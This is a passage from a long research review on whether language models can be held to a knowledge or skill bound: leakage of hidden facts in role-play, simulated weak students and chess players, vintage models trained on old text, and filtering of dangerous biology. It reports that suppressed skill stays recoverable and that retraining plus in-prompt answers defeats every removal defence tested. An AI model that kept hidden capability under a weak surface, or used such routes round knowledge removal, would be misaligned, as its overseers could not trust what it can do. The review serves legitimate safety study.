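| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 |

Different features mattered for different models. Changing only the layout of the record raised Gemma-4-31B from 0 to about 60 points, while changing only the character description raised Qwen3.8-27B from 9 to 68. Neither change alone had any effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so testing it with only the short prompt and each change separately would have shown no leakage.

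A developer who wants to rely on a knowledge bound therefore can't establish it with one kind of prompt. Four proprietary models did perform well in both formats, but users write many more kinds of prompts than these two. A test with too few trials can also miss rare leaks. Even if a model never leaks in 192 independent prompts, its true leakage rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a user who drew 100 outputs would have about a 79% chance of getting at least one leak.

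### Removing the fact from the prompt

The most reliable remedy was to withhold from the model what the character could not perceive. Zhang had the system rewrite each scene from the character's point of view before giving it to the model. For example, if someone hid an object out of the character's sight, the rewritten scene included only that the person appeared to put something away. Across the open-weight models and four kinds of hidden event, this lowered average leakage from 61 points to zero. The models still used permitted facts as often as before, and the hidden object's location no longer affected where characters searched.

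Having the models do the filtering was less reliable. One prompt told the model to list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list. This reduced leakage by about 65%, but six models often listed the speech that the character could not hear. In another version, models filtered the scene before answering and removed much of what the character was allowed to know. The system's rewriting avoids both problems, but only if its record of who can perceive what is correct.

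Editing the prompt cannot remove a fact that the model learned in training, such as the outcome of the First World War. The closest equivalent is to keep later facts out of the training data, as the builders of vintage models do.

Leaks of learned facts are also harder to measure. Zhang could change the hidden object and see whether the reply changed with it. To do the same for the First World War, researchers would need a second model trained on a history in which the war had gone differently. Without one, they have to rely on imperfect comparisons, such as the one between earlier and later forecasting questions.

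The low leakage of GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 in these scenes doesn't show that either could forecast events as a person in 1910 would. The scene record contains one forbidden sentence and states that the character did not hear or understand it. In contrast, a model's general sense of which wars were likely comes from many documents, and nothing in the prompt marks which parts of that sense a person in 1910 could have had.

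## Experiments with simulated students and weaker chess players

A ten-year-old can get questions wrong on a reading test even when the text in front of them contains every fact they need. A good simulation of that child therefore depends on the skill bound, because the model has to fail where the child would. Education researchers have run most of the experiments on this because they want cheap stand-ins for students when they try out exam questions or tutoring software.

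### Prompted students who get almost everything right

The simplest method is to describe the student in the prompt. In an early study, Benedetto and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 choose the answer that a student at a given level, from 1 to 5, would choose. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 0.92 with no student to simulate and 0.90 when simulating a student at the highest level. A top student might well score 0.90, so the model's score when simulating the weakest student is a better test.

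An and colleagues ran that test with algebra questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. They described five students, from a near-expert to a struggling student with "low mastery of most algebra concepts". When given a plain description of the struggling student, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 96.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each scored more than 99%. They then tried other prompts on the Gemini model.

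| Prompt for the struggling student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No student described | 100% |
| Description of the student | 96.8% |
| Description, with step-by-step reasoning | 100% |
| Description, with two worked examples | 96.6% |
| Level on a scale from 1 to 5 | 89.7% |
| List of skills, model answers as the student | 96.8% |
| List of skills, model predicts the student's answer as a teacher | 86.5% |

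Step-by-step reasoning removed even the small effect of the description. The prompt that lowered the score most asked the model to predict the student's answer. This is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues proposed, which was to have the model predict a person rather than play one. But 86.5% is still implausibly high for a student who has mastered little algebra. An and colleagues invented these students, so there is no true score to compare it with.

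Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, compared models with real pupils' scores. They gave 11 models questions from the US national assessment for grades 4, 8 and 12, with and without an instruction to answer as a pupil in a given grade. The instruction changed the models' scores, but no combination of model and prompt in the study matched the average pupil across subjects and grades. Some models did no better when told to answer as an older pupil than as a younger one. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) mentions a later test of more than 20 models with a similar result.

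*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) makes a larger comparison with real children, using nearly 72,000 answers from 2,359 pupils in Norway aged 8 to 11, who had read short texts and answered questions about them. For each pupil in half of the classes, a model was prompted to play a typical fifth-grader, who might not always answer correctly, and was given the same questions. The real pupils got 68.7% of the questions right, while the six models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Writing the prompt in Norwegian made almost no difference.

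Part of this gap could come from the temperature, which Balog and Bakken set to 0.7, since a low temperature sharpens a model's predictions. But the effect is small. If 70% of pupils get a true-or-false question right, a perfect predictor at that temperature gets it right

0.7^(1/0.7) / (0.7^(1/0.7) + 0.3^(1/0.7)) ≈ 77%

of the time, which is far below 96%. A more likely cause is post-training, which often rewards correct answers. All six models were post-trained, so their scores don't show how a base model would continue a real pupil's answer sheet.

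### Matching the average score

Balog and Bakken then tried to lower the average by telling two of the models to play a below-average reader who gets about two in three questions right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. This had almost no effect on Llama-3.3-70B, which stayed 27.7 percentage points from the real average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 7.3 points.

A cruder method matches the average almost exactly. The researchers took a model's answers to the ordinary prompt and changed each correct answer to a wrong one with probability

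(model's accuracy − pupils' accuracy) / model's accuracy

For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite this is (0.972 − 0.687) / 0.972, or about 29%. The errors then fall on easy and hard questions alike. Typically only about 20% of pupils got a question right when it asked them to tick every correct box, but if the model can answer such a question, it still does so correctly 71% of the time. It also fails 29% of the time on a question that almost every child gets right. A user who concluded from the average that the model performed at a ten-year-old's level would receive many answers that few ten-year-olds could give.

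Taking the text away also brought the average close to the real one. The model wrote down up to four facts from the text, then answered the questions with only those facts in the prompt. Keeping four random facts from a list of twelve worked about as well as keeping the four the model considered most important, so the amount of information mattered more than which facts were kept. As with hidden facts in scenes, removing information from the prompt limited the models more reliably than an instruction did.

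The table shows how far each simulation was from the real average. It also shows the rank correlation between how hard each question was for the simulated pupils and for the real ones, which is 1 if the order is identical.

| Simulation | Llama-3.3-70B: distance (points) | Llama-3.3-70B: correlation | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: distance (points) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
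| Typical pupil | 27.9 | 0.18 | 28.5 | 0.22 |
| Below-average pupil | 27.7 | 0.21 | 7.3 | 0.32 |
| Random errors added | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Four facts in place of the text | 3.7 | 0.30 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

The pupils in the other half of the classes were 2.6 points from this average, and the correlation between the two halves was 0.85. Random guessing had a correlation of 0.32, as high as anything in the table, probably because questions with several boxes to tick are hard for guessers and children alike. So the correlations of about 0.3 are weak evidence that a simulation fails on questions whose content children find difficult. The paper also notes that a real child may remember the wrong details or misunderstand them, while the simulated child keeps a few facts and paraphrases them accurately.

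### Too much skill and too little

A prompt can also push a model's performance too low. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein, 2026) gave models lists of the skills that a simulated pupil had and lacked. The models then answered four-option maths questions for grades 4 and 5. A pupil who knew nothing about fractions would get about 25% of the fraction questions right by guessing.

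When the grade 4 pupil was supposed to lack fractions, GPT-4o got 38% of those questions right. That is what a pupil would score who could solve about 17% of them and guessed the rest:

0.17 + 0.83 × 0.25 ≈ 0.38

Claude got none right. If there were about 20 fraction questions, a student guessing among four options would miss all of them only about 0.3% of the time (0.75^20 ≈ 0.003). A real pupil could score zero by applying the same false rule to every question. But a model can also score zero by working out the correct option and avoiding it, in which case its wrong answers help identify the right ones, and on a true-or-false test would identify all of them.

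Claude had followed its instructions, which called for consistent mistakes on the missing skills, and the researchers' scoring treated 0% as ideal. By that standard, instructions combined with examples of right and wrong answers worked well. The typical gap between the requested score (1 for a skill the pupil had, 0 for one the pupil lacked) and the actual score was 0.08 in grade 4 and 0.12 in grade 5. With instructions alone or examples alone, the gap was between 0.46 and 0.59. A prompt can therefore make a model fail at chosen skills, but a score of zero is a poor imitation of most pupils who lack those skills.

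### Setting the level without a prompt

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, blend a capable model with a smaller one that they trained to make mistakes. GPT-4o wrote the mistakes for this training, some of which came from misunderstanding a concept and others from carrying out a step wrongly. Before a language model picks a token, it gives each candidate a score known as a logit. The method mixes the two models' scores:

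blended logit = (1 − p) × weak model's logit + p × strong model's logit

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the strong model gives the right one a probability of 95% while the weak model gives it 20%. An equal blend gives it 69%, and a blend with p = 0.25 gives it 42%.

The researchers tested this on 422 maths questions from Eedi, an online learning platform with records of real students' answers. When they used prompts to set the level, simulated students at lower levels sometimes outscored those at higher levels. When the prompts listed what the student knew, the lowest level scored highest. The blends' scores stayed in the right order with three, five or seven levels. The researchers also tried adding random noise to the strong model on a set of science questions with short written answers. This also lowered the scores, but the answers were less like those of real students.

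Blending gives finer control over the average, but it doesn't make a good limit. In the example, the equal blend solves 69% of one kind of question, while the weak model solves 20%. The strong model's knowledge affects every answer unless p is zero, which leaves only the weak model.

An and colleagues instead use a program, not the language model, to decide which steps a simulated student can do. They broke an algebra textbook into 864 small facts and steps, and gave each student a probability of having mastered each one. For every question, the program looks up the steps that the solution needs and draws at random whether the student can do them. The language model only writes an explanation to fit the result. With this method, the struggling student scored 44% and the near-expert 85%.

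The researchers compared this with a control that made almost the same number of errors but scattered them at random. For a student who was weak on the early chapters of the textbook, the program produced an error rate 22 percentage points higher on the weakest skill than on the others, compared with a difference of 6 points for the control. The researchers had built this pattern into the program, so it isn't a discovery about language models, but it shows how different two students with nearly the same average can be. The method also works only when someone has already listed the steps of the solution, so it can't be used for the new research that the safety proposal was meant to produce.

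### Predicting one player's moves

The simulations described so far are of types of student, while *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models reproduce the choices of particular people, including 30 chess players on Lichess. GPT-5.4, prompted with information about the player, chose the player's actual move 23% of the time. Maia-2, a successor to the Maia chess models, did so 45% of the time when given only the player's rating. A language model with 4 billion parameters reached 51.5% after training on other players' games and then on 1,000 of the player's own records.

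In one position, three players chose three different moves. The trained models predicted all three, Maia-2 predicted the same move for everyone, and GPT-5.4 got all three wrong. These match rates don't measure whether GPT-5.4's wrong predictions were too strong or too weak, but they show that, at least in chess, a prompted chatbot's failures are a poor guide to what a model trained to predict can do. In mathematics the difference was much smaller, with 61% for GPT-5.4 and 64% for the trained models.

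The trained models' imitation of weak play depended on the prompt. When a player had made a mistake, Yang and colleagues gave the simulator a coach's comment on it, and the simulator then chose the best move 91% of the time. In one case, the comment suggested a queen check without naming the square, and the simulator found the right square. But some comments explained the correction outright, and the researchers had trained the simulators to follow advice. They also counted the best move as a success whether or not the real player would have found it. The 91% therefore does not measure hidden skill, but it shows that a simulated weak player can produce strong moves after one added comment.

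### What Maia-2 represents when it plays badly

When a model told to play like a weak player makes a weak move, the instruction may have removed the relevant information from the model's calculation, or the information may still be there without affecting the move. The move alone doesn't show which explanation is right. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested both on Maia-2, a model that takes a chess position and the ratings of both players, and predicts the move a human with the given rating would play. Maia-2 has 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, so the researchers could change the rating while keeping the position and the model's parameters the same.

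They searched Lichess games for positions where Maia-2's predicted move changed from a mistake at low settings to the best move at high settings, and never changed back. They kept the about 1.15 million positions where the move at the lowest setting reduced the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

To find out what the model represented, they used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. While Maia-2 processes a position, it produces a list of 1,024 numbers, z₁ to z₁₀₂₄. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

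P(concept is present) = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄ + b)

Here b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on positions where they know the answer, then test the probe on new ones. If the probe does well, the information is there and simple arithmetic can extract it.

Jiao and colleagues trained probes for 172 concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once or whether the piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. Half of the positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which typically varied by only about 0.6 percentage points between rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. Maia-2 could thus predict a move that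 loses a piece while its internal activity still showed that the piece was under attack.

This is less surprising given that the part of Maia-2 that first reads the board does not receive the rating, which is added only afterwards. All 172 concepts depend on the current position alone, so a low rating could remove them only if later layers erased them. Keeping them should also help the model predict moves, because some weak players do notice when a piece is under attack, and the model has to estimate how likely that is. Concepts that involve looking several moves ahead might behave differently, but Jiao and colleagues did not test those.

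### Getting strong moves from weak settings

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Jiao and colleagues tested whether the information at low rating settings was enough to choose good moves. They retrained only Maia-2's last layer, which turns the 1,024 numbers into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of the model's parameters. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts, with the best move as the correct answer at every rating setting, and tested each version on new positions with the same concept.

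The researchers also tried a method that doesn't change the model's parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to find the features most closely linked to each concept. They then amplified those features while the model was running. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move.

| Rating setting | Original model | Amplified features | Retrained last layer |
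|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features raised the lowest figure only to 16.3%. When the researchers retrained the last layer using only the highest rating setting, it still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, so it did not need training on the low settings.

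The last layer can only weight and add the numbers it receives, so the internal activity at low settings must contain most of what is needed to choose these moves. This is good evidence that a model's output can be limited while its knowledge remains. But the jump from 14.4% to 82.8% is a poor estimate of how much skill Maia-2 leaves unused in general, because the researchers kept only positions where the lowest setting fails and the highest succeeds. In ordinary positions, the settings will often choose the same move. The lowest band combines the lowest setting with the next one, so 14.4% is the average of zero and about 29%. The highest setting already found every one of these moves, so the experiment doesn't reveal any skill beyond what Maia-2 shows when it predicts strong players.

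Some of the improvement may also be new learning rather than old knowledge, because the layers were retrained on best-move labels. Each layer learned from positions that shared one concept, and in all of them the best move dealt with that concept. A layer trained on positions where the piece on e5 is under attack could do well by learning to move or defend that piece. Above the lowest band, the retrained layers on average did worse than the original when the position involved a different concept, which fits this explanation. Jiao and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that each concept has its own link to the choice of move. Amplifying features depends much less on the labels, which the researchers used only to choose how many features to amplify and by how much. However, it also recovered much less.

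Maia-2 is also a small model with a separate input for skill. A language model has to infer a person's ability from words, and it may use a different mechanism. Jiao and colleagues say their experiments do not establish that language models use the same mechanism as Maia-2.

Maia-2's low setting limits what someone who sees only the moves can get from it, since the model usually misses the best move in these positions. The setting offers little protection against someone who can retrain the last layer. By contrast, no way of reading the padlock model's internal activity would reveal the five digits, because its training data never contained them.

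### What a character believes and what is true

In language models, the closest experiments use probes to test whether a model represents a character's belief separately from the truth. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tests this with short stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor's belief is correct if she sees the swap, but otherwise she still thinks the jug contains oat milk. The researchers labelled each statement about the milk by whether it was true and whether Noor believed it. Only the stories in which she misses the swap can separate the two, because in the others a probe for the truth would also give the right answer about her belief. The paper concludes that models represent both the truth and the character's belief.

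A model can therefore reveal a fact that it represents the character as not knowing, which fits Zhang's results on foreign speech. However, playing a role can also weaken the model's representation of the character's limits, as happened when Bai and colleagues had Llama play historical figures.

Period authors are a harder case than Noor's story, because the model learned the later facts in training, whereas Noor's story gives the truth in the prompt. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that true and false statements differ along roughly one direction in a model's internal activity, so researchers can use probes to measure what a model treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies such probes to models in historical roles, and compares claims that people of the era believed with claims that the paper classes as false for the era. Suppose a model playing a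 doctor of 1840 says that bad air causes cholera. If the probe still marks the claim as false, the model's output is limited but its knowledge remains, as in Maia-2. If the probe marks it as true, the role has changed more than the wording, but the knowledge need not be gone, since the same model may give the modern explanation as soon as the role ends.

Fine-tuning may change a model more deeply than prompting can. Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can implant false beliefs that behave much like real knowledge, but that beliefs which contradict basic facts about the world remain brittle. A model would need many such contradictory beliefs to simulate a doctor from 1840 convincingly.

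## Removing knowledge by training only on selected text

A language model that has learned modern medicine has to avoid using it when simulating a doctor from 1840. Developers can avoid this difficulty by choosing what the model learns. Some leave out everything written after a certain date, which produces a vintage model, and others leave out a dangerous subject. The limit then depends on keeping the knowledge out of the training data rather than on the model following an instruction. This is harder than it sounds, and the model may lose other abilities too.

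### talkie and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, they trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on text from the modern web.

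On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin. Leaving out the questions that assumed things nobody knew in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and working with numbers.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the many errors software made when it transcribed talkie's training text from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. Models trained on the output of ordinary scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

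The style of the questions also affects scores. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Language Model from 1913* using HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. On scenes without modern content, the modern model Qwen3-4B scored 66.2% and talkie 51.2%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote some of these scenes as if they took place before 1800, Qwen3-4B fell to 54.0% while talkie scored 52.3%, so the gap shrank from 15 points to less than 2. Clumsy rewriting may explain some of Qwen3-4B's fall. But talkie is still weak for its size, since on the original questions it only matched GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters.

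### How later text gets in

A scanned book can contain text newer than its catalogue date. Levine and colleagues mention modern documents filed under the wrong year, and old ones with later introductions or footnotes. They filtered talkie's training data with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed, though it gave the wrong year for two of them. The announcement's text attributes this answer to an earlier model with 7 billion parameters, but a caption attributes it to the 13-billion-parameter one. According to Levine and colleagues, the larger model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

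Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913. The model still contained knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this knowledge to volumes from series that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The catalogue may give only the year such a series began, so later volumes can pass a filter based on that year.

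Chinese books are even harder to filter by date, because the large open collections don't say when they were published. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a model only on Chinese text written before 1840. The first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When Liu gave the resulting model the names of the emperors' reigns up to 1840, it continued with the next one, which began in 1851.

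For the second attempt, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify most of the books by date from their titles, categories and opening characters, and then deleted paragraphs containing certain late names and dates. Liu checked the result by searching for signs of late text that the cleaning had not used. The 12,262 remaining books included at least four written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor of 1924. The four late books made up 0.05% of the text. If the same share of talkie's training data were late, that would be

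260 billion × 0.0005 = 130 million tokens

or roughly a thousand books, which could easily cover the main events of several decades.

Better transcription can add to the problem. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems for reading scanned pages sometimes invent modern facts and insert them into the old text. They are building their own system to avoid this.

### What a test for leaks can detect

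One way to check a vintage model is to measure how much descriptions of historical events surprise it. The usual measure is

bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

where P is the probability that the model gives the description. Levine and colleagues applied this to nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. talkie's surprise rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues saw a similar rise around the cutoffs of several vintage models, while a modern Llama model's surprise stayed about the same.

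These results are good evidence that most later history is missing. But the measure is an average over many events, so a few leaked accounts of later events hardly change it. Relative to a modern model, the surprise of Liu's model was about 38% higher for accounts of events after 1840 than for accounts of events up to 1820. None of Liu's tests revealed the late material that Liu knew was in the training data. The surprise also began to rise well before 1840, because the court chronicles in the training data stop at 1820. A model's knowledge can therefore end earlier than its nominal cutoff on one subject and later on another.

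Luo and colleagues also asked models directly about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The table shows how often each model gave correct information beyond what was in the question.

| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, post-trained | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, post-trained on 1,000 examples | 20.5% | 0.3% |
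| TypewriterLM, post-trained on 287,860 examples | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, post-trained | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.5% | 0.0% |

A low figure in the last column is weak evidence that later knowledge was removed if the model also fails on events from its own period. TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, described no later events, but it could describe hardly anything else either. Dividing the figure for later events by the figure for the model's own period roughly corrects for this. If the post-trained talkie describes leaked events as readily as other events it has learned about, it has learned about 0.9 / 53.3 ≈ 1.7% of the later ones. The true share could be higher, because an event that appears in only a few stray documents is harder to recall, or lower, because some correct answers may be guesses.

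Under a stricter standard that also required the right year, talkie showed no leakage for any of the 1,025 later events. But its developers had already found some postwar history in its output. A developer who wants to know whether a particular fact has leaked has to test the model on that fact.

### Post-training with modern models

A vintage base model needs post-training before it can hold a conversation, but ordinary training dialogues would teach it modern facts and manners. Levine and colleagues therefore first trained talkie on questions and answers made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old books. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers to other prompts, and trained talkie towards the answers Claude preferred. On the judge's five-point scale for following instructions, talkie's average rose from 2.0 to 3.4. Finally, they trained talkie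 on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that using a modern model as the judge makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After the judging stage, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern web articles. A judge could also pass on hindsight without stating any facts. If it scored forecasts higher when they had turned out right, training would make such forecasts more common, much as conditioning on success does. They hope eventually to use vintage models as the judges.

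After post-training, talkie's leaks rose from 0.3% to 0.9%, but its correct answers about earlier events rose about sixfold. The simplest explanation is that it became better at expressing what it had already learned, so the table doesn't show that post-training taught it later facts.

Luo and colleagues restricted post-training more strictly. Every answer in TypewriterLM's training examples had to come from a pre-1913 document and use only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The researchers then trained the base model to write questions for many more. After post-training, TypewriterLM leaked about as often as before, as expected if most of its leaks came from misdated volumes. It also did much worse than talkie on events from its own period, though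 it is smaller and was trained on much less text.

### Python and physics

A model may still be able to work out knowledge that was left out of its training text. Levine and colleagues tested this with Python, a programming language from the 1990s. They showed vintage models a few example programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than their modern counterparts, whose training data included computer code, but they solved some problems, and their results improved slowly with model size.

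All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. One prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. A model could also try this change without understanding it, especially with 100 attempts. Either way, the prompt supplied nearly all the Python knowledge the answer needed.

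Physics would be a much harder test. Levine and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla built GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model, in a project called Machina Mirabilis. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, one version began as a base model trained only on text from before 1900, then was trained further on physics texts from the same period, and finally with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery.

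Success in such an experiment would be hard to interpret. According to the same model card, the standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, and a few pages on relativity could be enough to explain an apparent discovery. If the last stage of training rewards answers that agree with later physics, the reward also gives the model some of the knowledge that the developer removed from the text. Cristi Constantin, who trained a much smaller model as a hobby, discarded every undated document and still could not guarantee the cutoff. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026), he says the model may therefore be unfit for uses such as the Einstein test.

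A vintage model's failure to derive general relativity would mean just as little at present. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-1900's base model the harder part of ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science, and it scored 23.9%, about what guessing would give. talkie scored 35.6%. Models this weak would probably fail even if their training data contained everything needed for the derivation, so their failure wouldn't show that a strong vintage model would stay within the physics of its time.

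Old text may be too scarce to train a very strong model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, compared with 15 trillion in FineWeb, a collection of modern English web text. They think their collection would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. They also planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Ranke-4B, a series with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). Developers could add text written by modern models, but that might bring back the knowledge they had removed.

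Even a vintage model with no later text in its training data would contain more knowledge than most people of its time had. To write as someone in 1850, talkie has to leave out eighty years of later knowledge, and to simulate a farmer in 1930, it has to leave out what it learned from scientific journals. Underwood and colleagues found that talkie was better than GPT-4o at writing passages for a given historical setting, but only moderately good at matching the style of a particular decade. It tended to sound too modern for the nineteenth century, probably because more of its training text came from later years. The cutoff protects against knowledge from after 1930, but like any other model, talkie still has to leave out earlier knowledge that the simulated person lacked.

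### Forecasting share prices with a real cutoff

Finance researchers usually need a cutoff only a few years back, so they have much more text to use. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on web text in date order and saved a copy of the model after each year's text from 2013 to 2024. A web page archived in 2015 can't mention anything that happened in 2016, so later footnotes aren't a problem.

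Kelly and colleagues report that developers give up "very little" performance by training a model only on text from before a cutoff date. On seven standard tests, their 2024 model averaged 58.1%, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT, an earlier model of the same type. But LLaMA-7B averaged 66.1% and Gemma-3-4B 69.2%. On the easier ARC questions, their model scored more than 27 points below Gemma. The cutoff can't be the main reason their model did worse, since LLaMA-7B came out in early 2023 and so had no training text from 2024 either. Differences in the amount and quality of training are likelier causes.

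These models can show how much hindsight contributes to apparently successful forecasts. A common measure of a trading strategy is the Sharpe ratio,

Sharpe ratio = average return above a safe investment / standard deviation of that return

so a higher ratio means more profit for the risk. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) used financial news to predict the next day's share returns. A model with a real cutoff did about as well as leading models without one, and the paper concluded that hindsight gave only a modest advantage. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) reports a larger difference over a one-month horizon. The ratio was 1.38 for a ChronoGPT model that had learned nothing after 1999, 1.79 for RoBERTa and 3.62 for Llama-2.

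Hindsight alone is unlikely to explain Llama-2's result. RoBERTa was also trained on text written after much of the news in the test, yet its ratio was closer to ChronoGPT's. Llama-2 may simply be better at interpreting the news. The paper discusses both explanations and describes hindsight as most concerning for predictions over long horizons. This makes sense because prices react to a headline within about a day, so a model would gain little from years-old news unless its training text covered what happened afterwards. *DatedGPT* (2026) used a series of models with different cutoffs and found an advantage from later knowledge that was far too large to be chance.

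Researchers can also keep the full model and remove names and dates from its input. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, describes tests of whether such "blindfolded" models can still trade. Unlike the hidden facts in Zhang's scenes, the model learned what happened to the share price in training, and it can recall this from clues other than the company's name. For example, a story about an unnamed company recalling a new phone because its batteries catch fire points to Samsung in 2016. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites evidence that models recognise companies from such clues. Removing the clues as well would make recognition harder, but *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) warns that masking can damage the meaning of the text.

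### Leaving out a dangerous subject

A developer who wants a modern model without one kind of dangerous knowledge can remove that subject from the training data and keep everything else. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total.

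They tested the models on a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless facts. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On general tests, the filtered models did about as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

The filtering was also hard to undo. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over ten times more than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. One such method, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, but even further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly weakened this protection. This fits the Maia-2 experiment, where retraining the last layer recovered strong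 moves at weak settings. Retraining has to teach a filtered model the subject, but it only has to get a model with suppressed knowledge to use what it already learned.

However, the filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary of a research paper that contained the answer. A model that can search the web may find such a paper itself. Adding circuit breaking to the filter stopped the models from using answers given in the prompt, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and put the answer in the prompt. Adding false documents about the subject to the training data showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

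Filtering would probably work less well for hacking than for biology. A good programmer can find many security flaws without having read about attacks, because the flaws are in the code being examined. But a model probably can't work out a laboratory result in biology if neither its training data nor its prompt contains it.

More precise filters would not remove this difference. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which suppressed the target subject with less damage to other abilities and worked better in larger models. But its filter selected tokens by subject. The paper notes that an ideal filter would remove exactly the tokens that make a model more capable of something dangerous. For hacking, many of those tokens are probably in ordinary programming lessons, so removing them would also remove much of the model's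 ability to write software.

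## What leakage means for each safety scheme

A leak matters more for schemes that need the model to lack certain knowledge, or to leave it out, than for schemes that only need the predicted author to be human, since mentioning an extra fact doesn't stop the simulated author from being human.

| Scheme | Bound it depends on | What leakage does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict today's human researchers | Authorship | Little, unless the user needs secrecy or independent opinions |
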